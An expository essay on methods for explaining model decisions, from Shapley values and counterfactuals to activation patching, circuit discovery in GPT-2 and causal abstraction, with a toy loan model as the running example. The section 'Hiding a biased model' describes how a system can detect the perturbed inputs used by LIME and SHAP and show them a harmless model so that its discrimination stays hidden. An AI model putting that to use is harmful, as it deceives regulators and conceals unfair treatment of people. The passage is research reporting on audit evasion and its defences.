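The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a model, one treats the features as players and divides the difference between the model's output and its average output. The calculation starts with an average in which no feature has the applicant's value, then fixes the features one at a time and records how much the average changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its mean contribution over all possible orders. In the notation of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), simplified slightly,

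φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)].

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over all d! orders, and v is the average output when the listed features have the applicant's values.

The loan model has three features and therefore eight such averages. If all eight combinations of features are equally likely, the averages are:

| Entries fixed at the applicant's values | Average approval |
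|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| High income | 6/8 |
| Past default | 4/8 |
| No guarantor | 2/8 |
| High income, past default | 4/8 |
| High income, no guarantor | 4/8 |
| Past default, no guarantor | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

The model approves five of the eight combinations, four with a guarantor and one without. Fixing income first raises the average from 5/8 to 6/8, so income contributes +1/8. Fixing the default next lowers the average to 4/8, so the default contributes −2/8. Fixing the guarantor entry last lowers it to zero, so that entry contributes −4/8. The other five orders work the same way.

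| Order | Income | Default | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, default, guarantor | +1/8 | −2/8 | −4/8 |
| Income, guarantor, default | +1/8 | −4/8 | −2/8 |
| Default, income, guarantor | 0 | −1/8 | −4/8 |
| Default, guarantor, income | 0 | −1/8 | −4/8 |
| Guarantor, income, default | +2/8 | −4/8 | −3/8 |
| Guarantor, default, income | 0 | −2/8 | −3/8 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | +1/12 | −7/24 | −10/24 |

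The three values add up to −5/8, the difference between the refusal (0) and the average (5/8).

Much of the popularity of Shapley values comes from a proof that they alone have four properties, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Efficiency means the values add up to the difference being divided. Symmetry means two features with interchangeable roles receive equal values, and dummy means a feature that never has an effect receives zero. Linearity means the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game.

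Even with these properties, Shapley values don't show whether changing an entry would have changed the decision. Income receives +1/12, although changing it would not have changed this applicant's outcome and it is not in the smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal. Its value is positive because a high income makes approval more likely in some other combinations. Either clearing the default or adding a guarantor alone would have reversed the decision, yet the two features receive different values.

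The values also depend on which applicants are used for comparison. Suppose that only 10% of applicants have a guarantor, while high incomes and past defaults remain independent and as common as before. The average approval rate falls to 32.5%, and the Shapley values become about +0.12 for income, −0.36 for the default and −0.08 for the guarantor. The default now has by far the largest influence, although neither the model nor the application has changed. The lack of a guarantor has little influence because most applicants now lack one too.

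Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of averages doubles with each extra feature, exceeding a billion for thirty features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead develops provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks.

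### What does it mean to remove a feature?

A model usually cannot run with an entry missing, so "removing" a feature means averaging the model's output over values the feature might have had. A conditional average takes these values only from people who match the applicant on the remaining features, while an interventional average takes them from the whole population.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that has two inputs, copies the first and ignores the second. Each input is 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half, and the two always agree. Consider someone for whom both are 1:

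- With conditional averages, fixing the second input first raises the average output from 1/2 to 1, because everyone whose second input is 1 also has a first input of 1. Fixing it last changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/4, although the model ignores it.
- With interventional averages, fixing the second input never changes the average output. Its Shapley value is 0, and the first input receives the full 1/2.

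Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional average is the right one for finding what caused a model's output. The causes are the entries in the model's input, and a researcher can change one without changing the others or the person they describe. This requires no knowledge of how income and defaults affect each other in the world. A conditional average instead gives the output one should expect after learning some facts about a person.

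The distinction had caused confusion in SHAP, the popular software for Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They defined its values with conditional averages but used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages were the correct ones to use, and that attempts to get closer to the conditional averages made the method worse.

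A drawback of interventional averages is that they require running the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as different values for two inputs that always match in reality. This is reasonable for learning how the function behaves, but a dishonest developer can exploit it.

### Hiding a biased model

Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that LIME and SHAP can fail to reveal a model's bias. They built models that based decisions on race or sex alone, then trained a second model to distinguish real data from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP create. The combined system used the biased model for inputs that looked real and a harmless model for the rest. LIME and SHAP relied heavily on altered copies, so their attributions mostly reflected the harmless model.

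They tested the attack on data about American defendants, crime in American communities, and German credit applicants. In the simplest version, the harmless model used a single feature unrelated to race or sex. LIME ranked this feature first, in place of the sensitive one, for every test case in the first two datasets and 91% in the third. In 84%, 100% and 85% of cases in the three datasets, respectively, SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first.

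The attack on LIME left the biased decisions on real data unchanged. The attack on SHAP preserved fewer of them. The combined system agreed with the biased model on only 75% to 91% of test cases, depending on the dataset, so a lender using it to hide discrimination would have had to discriminate less.

The attack also requires a developer who knows roughly how the explanation method alters its inputs, and researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). The attributions reflected how the system treated unrealistic inputs, so they were not simply errors, but a regulator could easily mistake them for evidence of how it treated people.

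### Are attributions better than guessing?

Attributions can mislead even when nobody is being dishonest. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether a user can infer from attributions how a model would respond to a change in one feature. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline, such as the training data. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the same attribution as if its function were the whole model. SHAP meets both requirements, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

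Suppose the user wants to know whether an applicant's score rises or falls with income near its present value. The user sees the attributions and applies some rule to choose between "rises" and "falls". Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models where the score rises, and sensitivity the lowest over all those where it falls. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

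Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5 each and so achieves the same total. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that interests the user.
- The user cannot rule out a rich class of models, including functions made of joined straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

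A model whose only feature is income shows why this happens. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the model's average score. If two models give the applicant the same score and have the same average, they give income the same attribution, even if the score rises with income near the applicant in one model and falls in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models with more features, one can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution by adjusting the model's behaviour further away.

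The theorem doesn't apply to the loan model, whose features are all yes-or-no. It also doesn't rule out attributions working in other settings. Most methods correctly identify how a linear model behaves, and the gradient (the slope of the output at the present input) is reliable for small enough changes. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it doesn't show that attributions fail for the networks people actually train.

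Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether attributions could be used to identify which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

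A user with a specific what-if question can often answer it by running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature could shift the output by at least 1%. A formula from Bilodeau and colleagues implies that five randomly chosen runs would detect this sensitivity about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features together, they estimate that detecting it more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works best for questions about only a few features.

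*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that one can alter any game with three or more features so that a different ranking of the features is best, without changing any Shapley value. It traces this result and earlier negative ones to the linearity property. Shapley values summarize many averages in a few numbers (eight in three for the loan model), and linearity lets one change the averages in ways that cancel out in those numbers. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends attributions to groups instead.

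In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to counterfactuals. They ask how much an explanation adds to what the user already knows from the output. For example, three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models that approve or refuse each input. Learning that the applicant was refused leaves 128 of them, and also learning that clearing the default would have brought approval leaves 64.

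Continuous features allow infinitely many inputs, and a fact about one input may not help predict the model's output on any other. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of inputs. They prove that, by this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative about models that could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

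SHAP and counterfactuals both become informative if the user knows that the model is simple in a suitable way. SHAP is informative about shallow trees, and counterfactuals are informative when the user knows a limit on how fast the model's score can change. If an applicant's score would be well above the threshold at an income of £45,000, such a limit implies that it would also be above the threshold at £44,900. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers add information about the model's stability to their explanations.

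### Which explanation does the questioner need?

Several explanations can be true of the same output, and the most useful one may depend on who is asking. Watson and Floridi describe explanation as a game between Alice, who wants to understand an output, and Bob, who helps her by building simplified models of the system. They judge Bob's explanations by accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Relevance is the expected value to Alice of the best action she could take after hearing the explanation.

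In their main example, a bank lends only to people who are white or wealthy. Alice, a poor black woman, asks why it refused her. "Because of your finances" and "because of your race" are equally simple. They are also equally accurate, since a rule based on wealth alone and a rule based on race alone each give the wrong answer for one of the four combinations of wealth and race. But Alice is deciding whether to sue. Watson and Floridi value a lawsuit at +5 for her if race was the reason and −1 if wealth was, and they assume that either explanation would make her 90% confident in the reason it gives:

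- After the explanation about wealth, suing has an expected value of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so she doesn't sue.
- After the explanation about race, suing has an expected value of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4, so she sues.

Watson and Floridi call the first case "counterfactual eclipse", because a true but less relevant explanation hides the one she needs. They know of no method that guards against it. The example is a good argument for considering the questioner's interests, but it depends on Bob giving only one explanation. If he told Alice that either being white or being wealthy would have got her the loan, she would know that race had made a difference, and he wouldn't need to guess what she planned to do. Listing every counterfactual becomes impractical when a model has hundreds of features and thousands of possible counterfactuals, so someone must choose which ones to report.

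Watson and Floridi also object that LIME and SHAP don't let users choose what to compare an output with. By default, both explain why an output differs from the average, so they can't help someone who asks why an average credit score wasn't a good one. One can calculate Shapley values against any reference input, so this limitation comes from the software's usual settings. If one compares the refused applicant with the neighbour who differs only in having a guarantor, the guarantor feature receives −1 and the other two receive 0.

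## Which internal states caused the output?

Counterfactuals and attributions cannot distinguish the two loan models, because both models make the same decision on every application. A researcher has to intervene inside the network to find out which internal states led to a decision.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For the refused loan, it works like this:

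1. Choose two inputs that differ in the respect of interest. Here they are the refused application and the same application without the past default.
2. Run the model on the application without the default (the clean run) and save the activations. The unit *u* is 1 and the model approves.
3. Run the model on the refused application (the altered run). Now *u* is 0 and the model refuses.
4. Run the refused application again, but set *u* to its saved value of 1. The output is now 1 OR 0, so the model approves.
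5. Measure how much of the difference between the first two runs the patch restored.

For the last step, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses the formula

recovery = (patched score − altered score) / (clean score − altered score),

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. In the example, recovery is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1. The application still contained a default when the patched model approved it, so the default must have caused the refusal by switching *u* off.

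The choice of inputs matters. If both applications had included a guarantor, the model would have approved both, leaving no difference for a patch to restore.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines a set of components as necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and as sufficient if the behaviour survives when a researcher overwrites everything outside the set with activations from an altered run.

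Suppose an applicant has a high income, a clean record and a guarantor. With *u* switched off, the model still approves because of the guarantor, so *u* is not necessary. With the guarantor removed and *u* left on, the model also approves, so *u* is sufficient. The guarantor is likewise sufficient but not necessary. Someone who tested only for necessity, one component at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the approval.

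"Removing" a component means giving it some other value, and the result can depend on the value chosen. A common choice is the component's average. If all eight combinations of features are equally likely, *u* is on for two of them and averages 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.5 for triggering approval. But if 60% of applicants had high incomes and clean records, the average would be 0.6, and "removing" *u* would make the model approve everyone.

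Barez and colleagues write that researchers rarely find a set of components that is small, necessary and sufficient. A typical set explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), looked for the circuit behind one skill of GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out a behaviour. GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019, tiny by today's standards, with 12 layers that each contain 12 attention heads and an MLP block. An attention head moves information from earlier words to the position of a later one, and it "attends" most to the words from which it takes the most information. An MLP block processes each position separately.

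Each sentence in the task introduced two people and then had one give something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, before the model converts scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

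To remove a head, they replaced its activation with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name belonged in a certain place but erased which name it was and whether it had occurred before. They also invented path patching, which changes what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections unchanged. They worked backwards from the output, finding the heads that affected it directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on.

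The resulting circuit had 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | Produces a similar signal by attending from the second "John" to "went" |
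| S-inhibition | At the end of the sentence, attends to the second "John" and turns the name-mover heads away from that name |
| Name-mover | Attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and raises its score |
| Negative name-mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | Copies the name if the ordinary name-mover heads are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested some of these descriptions separately. For example, they calculated what a name-mover head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

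They then checked the circuit as a whole in three ways:

- **Faithfulness.** With every head outside the circuit removed, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness.** If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should affect both equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found some for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit failed this test.
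- **Minimality.** For every head, they found a situation in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original. Every head therefore contributed something, though some contributed little.

The completeness test was needed because a circuit can perform well while leaving out parts that the model uses. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads, the score fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but it was much easier to prove incomplete. Matching the model's performance is therefore a poor guide to which of two circuits explains the model better.

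The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while the rate was 0.4% with an extra mention of John instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also did not explain the MLP blocks, which they left in place, although the model could not do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer were removed.

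### Circuit tracing in 2025 and 2026

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long time, so researchers have automated the search. According to Barez and colleagues, a method called ACDC works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time and deletes those with little effect. This requires a separate run for each connection. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects from two runs and one calculation of slopes:

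estimated effect = slope of the score × (clean activation − altered activation).

The estimate can be badly wrong where the output changes abruptly. The loan model's output jumps from refusal to approval when the final sum passes 0.5. At *u* = 0 the slope is zero, so the estimated effect of patching *u* is also zero, although the patch reverses the decision.

A circuit made of heads and MLP blocks still needs interpreting, since few of these parts have an obvious meaning. Circuit Tracer, a 2025 method, therefore builds a replacement model that keeps the original attention heads but replaces the MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, networks that imitate the blocks using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people or other models can often describe what activates each one. For a single prompt, Circuit Tracer then draws a graph whose connections show how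 much one active feature directly contributes to another.

The method calculates these contributions with the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt, so the graph cannot show why a head attended to one word and not another. In the indirect-object task, the graph would leave out the most important step, in which the S-inhibition heads reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John".

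Barez and colleagues also note that the transcoders only approximate the MLP blocks, so the graph may miss part of the original mechanism. They add that the graphs can be too large to read unless researchers prune or group the features. Work in 2026 also extended edge attribution patching to individual prompts, including ordinary questions from users. Earlier studies had mostly looked for one circuit for a whole set of similar sentences.

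### Causal abstraction

We can know which parts of a network are important without knowing what algorithm it carries out. The theory of causal abstraction provides a way to test a proposed algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on either have corresponding effects.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run the algorithm on the base but set one of its variables to the value it would have for the source. They then run the network on the base, set the matching part of the network to the value it would have for the source, and compare the two outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the outputs agree.

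Suppose the proposed algorithm for both loan models is "*v* OR guarantor", where *v* means a high income and no past default.

In the first loan model, *u* matches *v*. Swapping *u* gives the same output as swapping *v* for all 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of base and source, so the accuracy is 100%.

The second loan model's two units stand for "income high OR guarantor" and "no default OR guarantor". When *v* is matched with either unit alone, the outputs agree for only 44 of the 64 pairs (69%). When it is matched with both, they agree for 40. The algorithm predicts every decision of both models, but the interventions show that only the first model works the way the algorithm describes.

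An accuracy of 69% is lower than the 81% that the second model would score if nothing in it were changed. Most swaps of *v* leave the algorithm's output the same, so a network whose output never changed would still usually agree with it. Accuracy can count as evidence only when it is compared with a baseline like this one.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions also doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, requires a separate group of neurons for each variable.

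### Distributed alignment search

Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons. Suppose a third loan model stores *u* and the guarantor entry *g* in two neurons, as *u* + *g* and *u* − *g*. The base is the refused applicant (*u* = 0, *g* = 0), for whom both neurons are 0. The source is an applicant with a guarantor (*u* = 1, *g* = 1), for whom the neurons are 2 and 0. Copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base gives 2 and 0, which transfers the guarantor along with *u*.

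Changing coordinates before swapping solves the problem. Half the sum of the two neurons is *u*, and half their difference is *g*. One converts both states to these coordinates, copies only *u*, and converts back. Both neurons are then 1, which represents *u* = 1 and no guarantor.

In a real network nobody knows the right coordinates in advance. Distributed alignment search learns them. In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, slightly adapted, each intervention produces the state

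ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D) A(h_base) + D A(h_source)].

Here A is the alignment map, which changes the coordinates, and A⁻¹ changes them back. D selects the coordinates assigned to the variable, and I − D selects the rest. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts A until the patched network gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure accuracy on interventions held out from training.

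Most studies restrict A to linear maps, such as rotations. This reflects the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction does not require A to be linear.

### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, the test becomes trivial. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it, as long as interventions use only values that some input could produce. The assumptions are:

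1. One could list all the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
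5. The network performs the task correctly.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Every input produces a different pattern of activations, so the map can in effect recover the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store that value in a separate coordinate. The spare coordinates preserve all other information. After a swap, the inverse map can return a pattern of activations from which the network will produce the algorithm's answer. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, regardless of what the network was computing.

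The theorem does not apply to the small loan models because they violate its second assumption. In the second model, for example, eight applications produce only four patterns in the hidden units. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are realistic for larger models. They prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, transformers, the kind of network behind language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training.

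A map that exists in theory might still be impossible to learn, so they also ran experiments on the indirect-object task, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". With a flexible non-linear map, the interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm could be aligned with them too. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

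The maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. In a separate task with a small network, no map got much above 50% accuracy for one of the three algorithms tested, apparently because the non-linear map was not powerful enough.

### The dilemma and some possible answers

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways. But if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from finding one that works. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

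One answer is to keep the linear restriction where there is reason to think it fits. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. The Pythia experiments also give linear maps some support. For the largest model, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot justify it formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

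Another answer is to report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small models trained to read information out of activations. They tried measures such as penalising complex probes but never agreed on one. Testing on new kinds of input seems more promising to me, since the maps for the indirect-object task failed when the names changed. Comparing the trained network with a randomly initialised one would also help. If the same kind of map succeeds equally well on both, its success is not evidence of anything the network learned.

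The linear restriction is not a complete safeguard either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the keys are". Someone adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones but has no connection to the output. An alignment map can still use a coordinate at 45 degrees to both this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises the values of both the neuron and the verb direction by 1. The rise along the verb direction may be enough to change "is" to "are". The model then appears to have used gender to choose the verb, although the gender neuron cannot affect the output.

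The paper reports such "parasite features" in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, which used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

### One network, many explanations

Even without flexible maps, several explanations may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

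They first looked for circuits that could compute XOR on their own, then for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had an average of about 536 consistent readings each. They also tried the reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

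One neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only activations above 1.5 count.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers but did not remove the problem. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

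XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so these tests ruled out fewer explanations than tests on a language model would. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models to show why. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several circuits may be equally small, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an explanation.

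Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, even if an incompatible one works equally well. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. However, someone who wants to know which steps the network takes cannot accept two incompatible answers. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for any parts it leaves out.

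### Do two networks share an explanation?

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work in the same way, without requiring a description of how they work. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

One test of whether two networks work in the same way makes variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than they resemble the other network's. If the two networks work in the same way, neither resemblance should be consistently stronger, and the test's score, called congruity, should be near 1. The score is near 0 when each network always resembles its own variants more.

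Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks built to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods and made 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same method had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting methods and counting methods.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, where earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights scored as equivalent, which suggests that researchers could study the small model to learn about the large one.

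The method only partly avoids the earlier difficulties. It measures resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, so it also assumes something about how networks store information. And to determine which parts of the language models could be safely altered, it depended on circuits that earlier researchers had found.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

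Setting *u* to its average of 0.25 puts the loan model in a state that no applicant could produce. Grant and colleagues show that interventions commonly do this, even when every value comes from a real run. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first neuron's value from the state at the far right of the circle with the second's from the state at the top gives a state about 1.41r from the centre, which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in experiments with three popular methods, including distributed alignment search.

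Some of these states are harmless. If the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, the intervention is still a fair test of how the network produces its output. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, meaning parts of the network that are inactive for natural inputs of the kind being studied.

Their example is a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. One of its units computes

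h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄,

with negative results set to zero. This unit is off for every natural input of either class. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, which changes one B state from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer "A". The patch succeeds, but by a route that the network never uses to recognise an A. In a version of the network with a third class, the same patch could also produce the answer "C" in contexts where neither the patch nor the context would have done so alone.

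As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search. It pushes each patched state toward the average of natural states in which the variables have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty made the patched states more natural without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, it also helped alignment maps work on classes absent from their training data. Staying closer to natural states lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

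### How certain is a measured effect?

A study may report that a circuit recovers 96% of a behaviour without saying how much this figure would change with more tests. Asiaee treats such figures as estimates of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions, and calculates how uncertain they are. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, a standard formula says that n tests will give an average within

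√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 and a probability of 95%, one needs 738 tests.

The formula assumes that the researcher chooses n in advance. People often check results as they arrive and stop when they like them, which makes chance successes more likely. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often the researcher checks. One version needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little. With a further correction, researchers can concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail and still get an unbiased average.

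On the indirect-object task, circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small had an average recovery between 96% and 97%. The adaptive version needed 102 tests to establish that the 13-head circuit recovered at least 90%, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

The other heads in the circuit may still be important, even though patching three heads did almost as well as patching thirteen. The three were name-mover heads, which act near the end of the computation, so their activations from a clean run already include the effects of earlier heads in that run. Patching in those activations restores these effects too, just as patching *u* restores the effect of a clean credit record.

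The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of tests. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then tested whether the simplified and original networks still agreed after replacing some units' values with those from another image. The best simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that an explanation is "99% faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it states which interventions the researcher used.

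Asiaee's guarantees concern only the accuracy of these estimates. An alignment map that matches an algorithm to a randomly initialised network could receive a certified score of nearly 100%, even though the network has learned nothing.

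## What is a part of a network for, and what does the network compute?

Suppose the refused applicant finds a guarantor. The loan model now approves the application, whether or not a researcher sets the unit *u* to 1. Yet *u* still seems to have the role of picking out high earners with clean records. An intervention measures a part's effect for particular inputs, but a statement of what the part is for goes beyond any one measurement. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true.

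### Two theories of function

Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) objects to the assumption, behind most earlier accounts, that stating a thing's function explains why it is there. On that view, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. But an artificial pump can also circulate blood, so an animal's circulation doesn't imply that it has a heart. Adding that a heart is necessary in normal circumstances doesn't help, because a left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood even though a person with a healthy right kidney can normally do without it. The unit *u* is in the same position when an applicant has a guarantor.

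Cummins thinks functions explain what the containing system can do. An assembly line can build a product because each worker can perform a simpler task and the tasks follow one another in the right order. A worker's function is whichever of their abilities we mention when we explain the line's. In general, a part has the function of doing something, relative to an analysis of a capacity of the whole, if

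1. the part is able to do it within the system, and
2. the analysis correctly accounts for the capacity of the whole, partly by appealing to this ability.

The loan model can sort applicants, and part of the analysis of this capacity is that *u* detects a high income combined with a clean record. The analysis covers all applicants, so *u* keeps its function even for those whose guarantor makes *u* redundant.

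One can analyse almost any capacity in this way, which is a difficulty for the theory. The heart's beat helps the circulatory system make its characteristic noise, but it would be odd to call making that noise the heart's function. Cummins answers that an analysis is more interesting the more the parts' abilities differ from the whole's in simplicity and in kind, and the more complex the parts' organisation is. He accepts that this makes function a matter of degree. By his standard the loan model is an uninteresting case, since it detects a combination of facts using a unit that does the same.

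Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) keeps the assumption, rejected by Cummins, that a thing's function explains why it is there. For Wright, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts make noise, but they aren't there because they make noise, so making noise isn't their function. In organisms, natural selection explains why a part is there. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. The theory also accounts for malfunction, since a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. Under Cummins's first condition, it doesn't have that function.

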